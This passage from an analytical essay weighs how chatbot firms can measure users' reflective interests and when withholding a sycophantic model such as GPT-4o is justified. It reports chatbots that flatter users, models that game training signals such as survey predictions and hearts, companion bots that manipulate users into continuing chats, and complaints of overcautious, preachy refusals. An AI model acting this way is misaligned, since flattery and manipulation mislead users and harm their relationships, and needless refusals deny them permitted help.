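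These trials used a long-term measure of use to correct a short-term one. They are good evidence about what keeps people on a platform, but a firm that wants to know whether people are better off has to measure that as well, and the effects are hard to detect. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people six months after it began favouring "meaningful social interaction", it found no difference in general well-being. A narrower outcome, such as whether the woman and her friend are speaking again, might be easier to detect. A two-year trial would also outlast several versions of a chatbot.

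Repeated choices may reflect what a product has already done to the person choosing, as Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply may be acceptable, but together they may make other explanations harder to consider. Usage logs can't show whether a model changes what people later ask for. A long randomised trial can, though Li and colleagues add that the average result can hide harm to a subgroup.

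### When the measure becomes a target

A measure can work well until a firm starts training on it. When Meta's researchers trained chatbots to earn hearts, one model learned to say goodbye too often. A survey prediction that correlates at only 0.2 with real answers is very prone to this kind of error. If a firm picked replies that scored two standard deviations above average on the prediction, users' real answers would be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Further training could widen the gap, because the model would learn to do whatever raised the prediction, even where the prediction was wrong.

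A chatbot can also raise survey scores by telling the user how much progress she has made this evening, whereas a video feed can only select items. If training rewarded "time well spent", such remarks might become more common whether or not they were true. Training on return visits would have similar risks. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, companion chatbots kept people chatting by hinting at one more thing to say, and a hint about tomorrow might bring them back.

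A firm can train on some measures and keep others only for checking the result. This helps, but the separation is hard to maintain. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a platform can pursue a metric: the ranking formula, feature launch decisions, a team's goals over 6 to 12 months, and company-wide goals. If a firm keeps a survey out of training but launches only the versions that score well on it, it is still selecting for high survey scores, just more slowly. The firm would need to change the questions from time to time and compare the answers with outcomes that the chatbot can't talk users into reporting.

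The signals have different weaknesses, so a firm learns more from several together than from any one. If the flattering model did better on ratings and return visits but worse on delayed ratings and choices made in advance, the firm would have good reason to doubt the first two signals. If it did better on all four, the most likely remaining error would be that users held a false belief they never had a chance to correct.

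| Signal | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | How a reply strikes the user | Praise can raise it before she has tested the advice |
| Session length | How long a conversation holds her | Usefulness, moreishness and padding all increase it |
| Return visit | Whether she comes back, given her alternatives | Habit, attachment, notifications and false beliefs can bring her back |
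| Survey on time well spent | Her own verdict on her use | Few people answer, wording changes the result, and those who quit are missing |
| Delayed rating | Her verdict once she has seen some results | She may not notice the harm, or may blame her friend for it |
| Choice made in advance | What she wants when calm | She may forget how much comfort is worth to her at midnight |
| Optional limit or break | Whether she wants less than she uses | Most people never change a setting, so low uptake proves little |
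| Long randomised trial | What a model causes over months | It may measure only use, hide harm to a minority, or outlast the model |

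## What should count as a person's reflective interest?

Delayed ratings, choices made in advance and long trials are all ways to estimate what users would want on reflection. A firm has to know what it is trying to estimate before it can judge the estimates. Most philosophical accounts start from what a person would want under better conditions than her current ones. They disagree about what those conditions are, and some philosophers deny that her wants determine what is in her interest at all.

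### What she would want if she knew more

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi (1977) distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones shown in behaviour, and they may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. Harsanyi still takes the person's own wants as the final test of what is good for them, a principle he calls preference autonomy. On this principle, saying that someone wants something bad for them can only mean that it conflicts with what they want at a deeper level.

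The woman who has quarrelled with her friend is angry at midnight and thinks the flattering model gives a balanced view. If she would pick the candid model when calm and aware that the flattering one agrees with nearly everybody, her true preference is for candour. But if she would still want an hour of sympathy, that is her true preference, and on Harsanyi's principle nobody else's view of how she should spend the evening can override it.

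In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi applies the idea to drug addiction. Some addicts decide after careful thought that they would be better off without the drug, and this is their informed preference even if they seldom manage to resist. Others think just as carefully and decide to carry on, and Harsanyi accepts that preference too. He expects most people who are dying in pain to want painkillers, but mentions that Freud refused strong ones because he valued a clear head more. Chatbot users who know all the facts might also differ in how much they value comfort and candour.

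Harsanyi also argues that people want real love and respect, even if they could never tell the illusion from the real thing. He therefore expects informed preferences to give less weight to pleasures that depend on a mistake. The woman's pleasure at hearing "you were right" is one of these if she mistakenly believes that the model judged the case, but her pleasure at a kind word about the lost holiday may not be.

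The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test in 1979, but his is a procedure. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. The woman might picture her friend typing the other side of the story into the same app and getting the same support. Her wish for the model's verdict fails the test if it then fades, because it depended on her not thinking about this. If she still wants the verdict after several evenings of this exercise, the wish passes, no matter how bad for her an outsider thinks it is.

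Both accounts oddly imply that a fully informed woman would have no reason to ask either model, because she would already know who was right. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser to her actual self. On his view, what is good for the actual woman is what the adviser would want her to want, given her real situation and ignorance.

The adviser knows how the quarrel will turn out and how the woman will take a blunt reply at midnight. If she would close the app in tears and ignore the advice, the adviser may well recommend comfort tonight and candour tomorrow. These recommendations are consistent, because what suits her can change overnight. A firm that asked her to choose one model permanently would miss that change. The adviser might also want a reply that neither model offers, such as one that is kind tonight and leaves the verdict until morning.

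### Desires about desires, and goods that need no endorsement

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to the desires people have about their own desires. He compared two addicts, one who hates his craving for a drug and wishes it would not move him to act, and another who is content to have it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but the contrast also suggests a standard for well-being. The flattering model serves a desire the woman disowns if she wishes she didn't want flattery, but one she accepts if she is happy to be someone who wants a little after a bad day.

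This fits the woman who promises herself at lunch to stay off the app that evening. It fits less well the woman who thinks the flattering model is impartial, because she may be content with her wish to consult it. A desire about a desire can also come from someone else. She may wish she didn't need comforting only because her sister looks down on people who do. If she had talked herself into that wish because it seemed sophisticated, Harsanyi would call it spurious and would not count it among her real preferences.

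On objective accounts of well-being, some things make a life go better whether or not the person wants them. The fictional ethicist in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues lists close friends, meaningful work and good health. If that is right, losing a good friend is bad for the woman even if she comes to prefer life without her. An evening of sympathy needn't be bad for her, though, since comfort could also be on the list.

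The usual objection to such a standard is that it might have nothing to do with the person it judges. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based accounts to the intuition that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person. A list is also too general to settle most disagreements. It may include friendship, but the firm can't use it to decide whether a particular friend, who may cancel every time, is worth keeping.

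The accounts differ on whether the woman's choice of the flattering model reflects her interest. The table compares them in three situations.

| Account | She wrongly thinks it is impartial | She knows it takes her side, and wants comfort tonight and a verdict tomorrow | After a year of flattery, she knows everything and wants nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: informed, careful and calm | No, if the truth would change her mind | Yes | Yes |
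| Brandt: survives vivid facts | No, if the wish would fade | Yes | Yes, if the taste survives |
| Railton: informed adviser | Probably not | Yes | Depends on what the adviser makes of the friends she has lost |
| Frankfurt: content with the desire | Yes, if she is content | Yes | Yes, if she is content |
| Objective goods | No, if it costs her the truth or a friend | Yes, if the harm is small | No, if it has cost her close friendships |

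### Can anyone be fully informed?

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that these accounts are unworkable because some knowledge comes only from experience. To compare two lives, the adviser must know what each is like to live. If she lives them one after the other, memories of the earlier life will affect how she experiences the later one. If she forgets each life before starting the next and regains all her memories at the end, the judgements she formed in different lives may conflict, with no way to decide which to accept.

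The woman's choice involves the same problem on a small scale. If the comfort fades once she learns that the model agrees with nearly everyone, that knowledge prevents her from judging firsthand what the comfort was worth.

*Against utilitarianism*, an online essay by the writer gwern, collects replies to Sobel and adds that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs, which is more than we ask of any other way of making decisions. Stephen Campbell replies that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and compares it to ranking flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that a judge must adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it.

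A firm can settle for much less than full information. Knowing how often the model sides with the user and how similar quarrels have ended would help the woman a good deal, without her having to sample every possible life. But somebody then has to decide which facts are relevant, and a firm that wanted to keep its flattering model could leave out the unfavorable ones.

Connie Rosati questions the adviser's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had absorbed a thousand possible lives might find a quarrel about a holiday trivial, and the woman could fairly ask why she should listen. Beaulieu (1997) describes Rosati's related worry that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu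 replies that her ideals are among her motives. If the woman would like to be someone who can take criticism, an adviser who starts from all her motives will take that wish into account.

The reply works for ideals the woman already has, but it is less clear what to say about ideals she would form only after learning much more. According to gwern, Beaulieu welcomes such changes. That is reasonable if the new facts have exposed a mistake, but if they have merely turned her into someone with different tastes, Rosati's question still needs an answer.

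David Enoch, whom gwern quotes, asks why anyone would correct a person's desires at all. We check that a watch's battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right. Similarly, if something is good for a person because she wants it, it seems odd to require that she want it under ideal conditions.

This objection is weaker when she wants something that doesn't depend on her attitude. Her wishes can't change who behaved badly or whether her friend will ring, so learning these facts makes her choice better evidence of her interest. But the value of sympathy tonight may depend almost entirely on how she responds to it. In that case, a firm needs a stronger reason to correct her than the fact that she could have been better informed.

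### Is there a rational chooser inside?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a different objection to economists who try to recover people's true preferences from inconsistent choices. They argue that there may be no such preferences to recover. They cite Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is the mistake.

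Economists who "purify" such data assume that the person would have one consistent preference if nothing distorted their reasoning. Infante and colleagues say that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. To test this view, they imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control.

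SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there is no formula for how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If reasoning doesn't settle the question and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the display, he can take it without making an error in reasoning. His choices can therefore vary with the display, just as Joe's do.

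Suppose the woman had the same powers. She could know how much comfort the flattering model would give her and how it would affect the friendship, and still lean towards flattery at midnight and candour on Monday. If so, the firm would have no hidden preference to discover, however much data it collected.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, households sometimes pay more than they need to for the same energy because tariffs are complicated, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Someone who wants a fair verdict makes a similar mistake by asking a model that agrees with everybody, because it can't give one. The critique is therefore most persuasive when a user is trading comfort against candour, and it does little to defend a choice based on a false belief about the model.

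*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would fit together without assuming that the person contains an inner rational agent. That answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't determine which choice the woman should give up, since she could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either the midnight choice or the Monday one.

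Daniel Hausman, one of the people Infante and colleagues criticise, recommends purifying preferences before using them to measure welfare. But he treats preferences only as evidence of well-being, and denies that well-being consists in satisfying them, even when they are informed and rational. In *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to his response, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. The distinction between well-being and evidence of it matters for a firm because evidence can be useful without being complete or perfectly consistent.

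Infante and colleagues would also allow economists to adjust inconsistent data to fit a workable model, provided that they don't claim to have found anyone's real preferences. A doctor treating an unconscious patient might reconcile conflicting answers from an old survey in this way. A firm that merged ratings, settings and delayed surveys into one score would be doing much the same. The score might be useful for comparing two models, but the firm would not be justified in telling users that it shows what they really want.

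### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden's alternative is to ask what opportunities people have, rather than look for their corrected preferences. On this view, it is good for people to be able to get what they might choose, whether or not their choices are consistent. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists should advise citizens instead of an imaginary benevolent planner. A citizen who knows that her choices vary with her mood may still want other people to respect them.

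The firm would then offer the woman both models, describe them accurately and make it easy to switch. It wouldn't have to decide whether her judgment is better at midnight or on Monday. Accurate descriptions are essential, because if the "candid" model also flatters her, she doesn't actually have the opportunity to choose a candid one.

However, more options aren't always welcome. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, having the flattering model available makes the woman worse off even if she never uses it, because she has to resist it. Sugden's defenders could propose letting her lock herself out of it, since the chance to restrict oneself is also an opportunity. But a lock she sets on Sunday removes an option she may want at midnight, so the firm again has to decide which of her choices to respect.

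The opportunity standard is also of little help in setting defaults. Few people change their settings, so most will use whatever model the firm gives them. The firm has to decide how much that model should flatter users, and for that it needs some view of what is good for people who haven't chosen.

### When the chatbot has created the taste

So far the woman's preferences have come from somewhere other than the chatbot. But in the case we now return to, a year of the chatbot's flattery has left her unwilling to put up with disagreement, a change that would once have dismayed her. We can suppose that she is now calm, well informed and content.

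In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist discusses someone who will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. Chatbots may pose the opposite problem. If using a model leads people to like its manner, they will endorse flattery or candour depending on which they got. A firm that surveyed both groups after a year would find them satisfied, but would learn little about which model had been better for them.

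In his later paper, Harsanyi counts only a person's present informed preferences. He presents this as an advantage because it avoids weighing past and future desires against present ones. But the verdict then depends on when it is made. By this standard, the change in the woman is against her interest when judged on the first night, but the result is in her interest when judged a year later. The firm could create a taste and then cite it in its own defence.

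Letting the earlier woman decide isn't satisfactory either. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as having a child, are transformative. They teach people something they could not have known beforehand, and they change what those people care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't simply consult her present preferences, because she doesn't know what parenthood will be like for her and her preferences may soon change. Paul suggests that such a person can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she will become.

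A year of flattery fits this description only in part. The woman already knows what praise feels like, so her earlier judgement is less ignorant than that of someone imagining parenthood. But the year may change how much she cares about being challenged, and this could happen so slowly that she never decides on it. Someone who opens an app for advice about a quarrel does not know that they are taking a large step, as new parents usually do. A firm could at least ask her in advance whether she would accept a year of pleasant conversations if they left her less able to tolerate disagreement.

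Scholars have also long written about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get. Jon Elster took his example from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that deprived people may learn to want little, so their contentment doesn't show that they lack nothing. If the woman's friends drift away and she then decides she never liked people who argue, her new preference is suspect for the same reason.

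But we can't dismiss a preference just because something outside the person caused it. The woman may value candour only because she grew up with blunt parents. If outside influence disqualified a preference, we would have to dismiss her preference for candour as well as her preference for flattery.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) draws on philosophers who ask whether a change in values corrects something. One value may improve on another if it corrects an error or omission in it. Suppose the woman explains, "I used to take the blame for everything." The months of support may have taught her something, and if so, her later view has the better claim to represent her reflective interest. If she can only say that arguments upset her more than they used to, she hasn't found anything wrong with her earlier view. This test is more promising than a rule that always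 favours the earlier view or always favours the later one.

Asking a user for her reasons has a weakness with chatbots, because a flattering model can supply the reasons too. If it has told her every evening that she takes too much blame, she may sincerely repeat this whether or not it is true. The firm could ask her again after she has spent some weeks away from the model, and see whether her reasons still seem good to her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. A firm that checks only whether its model satisfies users' stated preferences can't tell whether it has respected users or shaped what they want.

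### What AI researchers propose

Engineers usually try to align AI systems, or make them act as people intend or value, by having them learn and satisfy people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that informed preferences are only a partial improvement as a target. They help when someone's wants change because she has learned or thought more, but not when her values drift, she deliberately takes up a new way of life, or she adapts to an addictive environment, since her new preferences are then no better informed than her old ones.

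A system that serves a user's current preferences may also change them in ways she would not want. Researchers could instead add up her preferences at different times, but they would have to decide how much weight to give each time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that such a sum would treat her as a series of moments and ignore what makes her one person.

They propose to align a general-purpose chatbot with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may be wrong about what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating the person, and it respects other people's interests. If the woman asked who was right, it might say that it had heard only one side, but still tell her what it thought of her message and mention how the friend might see things.

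Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much of current training already works this way. When paid annotators compare replies, they mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they would personally enjoy. On this reading, annotators' comparisons and users' thumbs-up are different kinds of evidence, even if a firm feeds both into the same formula.

The ideal of a good assistant still has to be specified. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer suggestions and leave the final standard to agreement among the people it affects, who would presumably include the friend. Some users may not want an assistant at all. For someone who wants company late at night, the right standard might be closer to that of a good companion, and people may disagree more about what a good companion does.

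Edelman and colleagues object that a record of preferences mixes a person's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts work before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or merely under pressure. Economists can try to filter the record, but they must then decide, on grounds outside it, what counts as full information or a distorting condition. Asking about satisfaction doesn't avoid the problem, because a satisfied user may have got what she wanted or may have been subtly manipulated. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period wouldn't be enough either, since a person who is hooked on something can stay satisfied with it for months.

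One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which record what a person cares about and why, as well as how they rank the options. In one method, Klingefjord and colleagues use a language model to interview people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants say what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, rather than just voting for an outcome or offering a slogan. The researchers treat these criteria as values unless they are merely means to something else.

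A firm could ask the woman what she looks for when a friend gives her advice after a quarrel. She might say that she wants somebody who notices what she has left out and is still on her side at the end. The firm would learn more from that answer than from a thumbs-up. Edelman and colleagues give the example of conflicts between honesty and tact, where respect for the other person may explain when each should come first. The woman's wish for an honest ally could similarly explain when to put candour or comfort first.

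Proponents of thick models acknowledge that the models remain mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Interviews have a further weakness, since Ibrahim and colleagues' studies suggest that people may not like what they say they want. The firm also has to decide what counts as a value. If it accepts only enduring values, it may discard a user's wish for comfort at midnight as a passing mood, although Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton could all count that wish as part of her interest.

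### What a firm could use

Almost all of these accounts discount a choice that the woman would drop if she learned what the flattering model does. Frankfurt's test is the exception, and even Sugden's standard requires that she know what is on offer. A firm can therefore correct such mistakes without deciding which account is right. Every account also allows for comfort that she chooses knowingly and without giving up much, so a firm can't assume that users would always prefer candour on reflection.

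The firm could tell her how often each model sides with users, then ask her, both on a calm day and after a quarrel, what she wants in each situation. It could also ask for her reasons, since these may reveal a mistaken belief or a change she regards as an improvement. If her answers agree, most of the accounts would treat them as good evidence of her reflective interest. If she is well informed and her answers still conflict, Harsanyi would look for what she would want in a better state of mind, while Infante and colleagues would say there may be nothing further to find.

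The accounts differ most on the woman whose taste has changed. Suppose she spends a month away from the flattering model, learns everything relevant about it, and still prefers it to the friends she has lost. Harsanyi would accept her preference. Someone who thinks close friendship is good for people whether or not they want it would say that the chatbot has left her worse off. Another survey can't settle this, because the two sides could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about what makes her life go well.

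## What would justify withholding a model that users prefer?

Firms have to decide which models to offer even though philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. OpenAI faced this decision several times with GPT-4o. It rolled back the sycophantic update of April 2025 but kept an earlier version of the model in ChatGPT. Some users liked GPT-4o so much that they protested both times OpenAI later tried to remove it.

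### The removal and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users objected so strongly that the company brought the model back for paying subscribers only.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models now offered what GPT-4o's users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It announced no change for developers who build GPT-4o into their own products. According to OpenAI's help pages, organisations could keep using the model until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Individual subscribers therefore had 15 days' notice, compared with about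 nine weeks for organisations using custom GPTs.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users as early as April 2025, and 0.1% of that is half a million people. The 0.1% figure also seems to cover all users, although only subscribers could still pick GPT-4o. If 5% of users subscribed, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

OpenAI reports that subscribers who wanted GPT-4o restored in August gave two kinds of reason. They needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The Decoder adds that some people had become attached to the model. Someone who brainstorms with GPT-4o can learn to use another tool, but for someone who has confided in it every night, losing it is closer to losing a confidant.

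OpenAI responded by letting users of its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings may help people who liked GPT-4o's tone, but they are less likely to console someone who missed that particular model. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, so anyone who had switched to it had to switch again.

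### Four ways to keep people from a model

If a firm concludes that its flattering model is bad for the woman who quarrelled with her friend, it could withhold the model, retire it, make the candid model the default, or add warnings and limits.

If the firm never releases the model, the woman misses out on an option, but she hasn't built her evenings around it. She also can't complain, because she doesn't know the model exists. If the firm retires the model after a year, she loses something she is used to. If the firm makes another model the default, she can still find the flattering one if she looks, although most people never change their settings. A warning takes nothing away from her. A limit, such as a short pause before the model drafts a message to her friend, slows her down a little.

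When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, only subscribers could choose between it and GPT-5. The launch of GPT-5 therefore ended up changing the default model for subscribers, but it still removed GPT-4o for anyone who couldn't afford a subscription.

### Is it paternalism to decline to sell something?

Paternalism means limiting or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The classic argument against it is in *On Liberty* (1859), where John Stuart Mill holds that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. A firm that withholds a model doesn't compel anyone. Similarly, a bookshop that refuses to stock books on astrology leaves its customers as free as before, so on Mill's principle they have little to complain about.

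Later philosophers have defined paternalism more broadly. Gerald Dworkin defines it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because you think it will do them good. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that even a refusal to help can be paternalistic, if it comes from distrust of someone's judgement about matters that are theirs to decide. On both views the motive matters. The firm is being paternalistic if it retires the flattering model because it thinks the woman shouldn't want sympathy, but not if it does so to save money, although she loses the same thing either way. She could ask a rival's flattering chatbot about her quarrel instead, which makes the firm's refusal less of an imposition but also less likely to help her.

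Paternalism is easier to defend when a person doesn't understand what they are doing. Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought the passer-by should only give a warning, unless the person crossing is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. A chatbot firm almost always has time to give a warning. The woman may be too agitated at midnight to take it in, but the firm can repeat it on Monday.

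In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into what he called soft paternalism. A soft paternalist may interfere with a choice that endangers only the chooser if the choice isn't substantially voluntary. They may also interfere for long enough to find out whether it is. Ignorance, pressure and strong emotion can all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which would override fully voluntary choices too. He also thought riskier choices, and those whose harm would be harder to reverse, should have to meet a higher standard of voluntariness.

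On this view, a message that could end a ten-year friendship needs more scrutiny than a sympathetic chat before bed, which needs hardly any. Before drafting the message, the model might ask the woman whether she wants to hear how it could sound to her friend, and she can say no. The firm could also tell her how often the flattering model sides with users and ask her to choose again. If she then calmly chooses the flattering model, soft paternalism gives the firm no reason to take it away.

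Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a milder kind of intervention in *Nudge* (2008). They want firms and governments to present choices in ways that leave people "better off, as judged by themselves", while keeping every option open. Making a candid model the default, with an easy switch to the flattering one, would fit this description. Withholding the flattering model would remove an option, so a firm needs a stronger argument for it than for changing a default, even if its aim is the same.

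"As judged by themselves" is also ambiguous when people's judgements change. Sunstein later distinguished between people who already have a clear preference, people with a self-control problem, and people whose preference depends on the nudge itself. People in the last group may be content with whichever option they get, so if users are in that group, a firm can't justify retiring the flattering model by finding later that they are happy.

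### Four grounds for withholding

A firm might withhold the flattering model on four main grounds. The table shows whether each requires the firm to override what the woman wants, and the mildest remedy that might be enough.

| Ground | Does it override what she wants? | Mildest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She misunderstands what she is getting | No, if she would switch once she knew | Tell her how often the model takes users' side |
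| Flattery defeats the purpose of her question | No, if she wants a real verdict | Answer candidly when she asks for one |
| The model's pull bypasses her judgement | It may override what she wants tonight | Remove manipulative replies, and let her lock the model in advance |
| The model harms other people | Yes, but not for her own good | Have the model raise the friend's side |

If people misunderstand a model, a firm can usually do better by informing them than by withholding the model. Suppose it tells 1,000 regular users how often the flattering model agrees with people, and 700 switch to the candid one. Withdrawing the flattering model would then affect only the 300 who still want it. Withdrawal would help only if the information failed to reach people, or if they kept believing the model's verdicts after learning how it works.

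People don't always know how much they rely on a chatbot. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people hand over subjective personal questions to language models, from moral judgements to decisions about what to do. They built a tool that let 52 people donate their chat histories, about 140,000 prompts in all, while protecting their privacy. Participants were often unaware of how much they used AI in this way and were dissatisfied once they saw the analysis. This kind of use also increased between 2023 and 2026 in two public collections of prompts.

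Participants were judging their own behaviour, so this dissatisfaction is closer to what a firm needs than an outsider's disapproval would be. But 52 volunteers are a small sample, and people may feel uneasy about almost any habit when a researcher shows them a count of it. The study also concerned reliance in general, and people could regret relying heavily on a candid model too.

A firm doesn't need a survey to make the argument about purpose. The woman asked who was right. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she was. If the flattering model sides with 95% of users whether they are right or wrong, its answer should leave her estimate at 50%. If the candid model is right 80% of the time whoever is at fault, her estimate should rise to 80% if it sides with her and fall to 20% if it doesn't. The flattering model has therefore failed at the task she gave it.

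The argument for withholding a flattering model fits OpenAI's aim that people should leave ChatGPT "having done what you came for", but it depends on what the user came for. If she writes that she knows her message was harsh and just wants some company, the flattering model does what she asked. The argument can therefore justify changing how a model responds when users ask for a verdict, but it gives little reason to withhold the model from people who want comfort.

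It is hard to tell when a model's appeal bypasses a user's judgement. In a study of how people use Claude for emotional support, Anthropic says it wants to avoid AI systems that exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue at the expense of their well-being. But songs and charming friends also affect people's emotions, and few people would want those withheld. One way to identify exploitation is to ask whether the appeal would last if the user understood what was behind it. If a companion chatbot hints that it has one more thing to say, the hint loses its appeal once the user learns that the chatbot has nothing to add. A kind word, however, may still appeal to a user who knows that the model is kind to everyone.

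This test won't detect every problem, because people can understand how something affects them and still crave it. If the woman knows exactly how the flattering model works, tries to lock it on Sunday and struggles to stay away at midnight, an explanation won't help her. A firm that supports her lock overrides her midnight choice on her own instructions. Her request gives the firm no reason to lock out users who never asked for a lock.

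If someone understands flattery, wants it and is in full control of her use, a firm could justify withholding it only because it harms other people. Mill accepted the same justification. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who got flattering replies were less likely to apologise, so the flattery that comforts the woman also does some harm to her friend, who never chose it.

But the harm must be fairly serious to justify withholding a model. A loyal sister might also tell the woman that she was right, and we wouldn't stop the sister from taking her calls. A model with hundreds of millions of users has a wider effect, because it may make people slightly less willing to apologise in a great many quarrels. Even then, the firm could have the model mention the friend's side before considering whether to remove it. The case for withholding is stronger when a model encourages threats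 or violence, because the other person may be hurt much more seriously.

### The case against withholding

A firm that withholds a model has its own interests at stake in the decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of three goals. Retiring a model may also save money and staff time, and OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. Neither motive is wrong, but a firm acting on them may be tempted to describe its decision as concern for its users.

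A firm's interests can also favour keeping a harmful model. Mill opposed banning alcohol, but he thought sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified restricting them. *Claude is a space to think* similarly argues that adverts would give Anthropic a reason to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return, which might not be the same as helping them. That is persuasive, but a firm that sells subscriptions also gains when people return. Since financial motives can favour either keeping or withholding a model, the best response is to let outsiders see the evidence.

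Many users may also get comfort from flattery without being harmed. Suppose that in one month a flattering model gives each of 1,000 users 2 points of comfort, but 20 of them fall out with friends because of it and lose 50 points each. The comfort totals 2,000 points and the harm 1,000, so a firm that simply added up the points would keep the model. The 20 could fairly object that other people's comfort doesn't make up for their lost friendships, but the other 980 could just as fairly object to losing a model that had never hurt them.

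The firm may not have to choose between these groups if the harm is concentrated in a few kinds of conversation. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The study describes these two subjects as exceptions. If that pattern holds for other models, a firm could make replies about relationships more candid without changing its model's manner elsewhere. However, these percentages measure how often the model was sycophantic, not how many people it harmed.

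Withdrawing a model can itself cause harm. Someone who has confided in it every night for a year may lose a source of comfort at a bad time, and may take the new model's different manner as a rejection. This is a strong reason for a firm to withdraw a model slowly, but a weaker reason to keep it forever, because firms would then have the best excuse for keeping the models people found hardest to give up. A firm should therefore be most cautious before release, when nobody has become attached.

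Too much caution also has drawbacks. In its retirement notice, OpenAI says users had complained about unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". The firm also fails the woman if she asks for comfort and gets a lecture on fairness.

### What firms and lawmakers have promised

In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI wrote that it preferred to make as many of its rules as possible into guidelines, to "avoid being paternalistic". A model can set guidelines aside when the context suggests that the user wants something else. OpenAI also aimed to give users as much autonomy as was safe and feasible.

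The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives reflection a larger role. OpenAI doesn't want its model to tell people what it thinks they want to hear, though most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). One of the spec's five core values is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

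The new Spec also addresses the conflict between choice and reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also its warning that a model which privately decides what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her think about it, but it should not act as if she has already made the decision it predicts.

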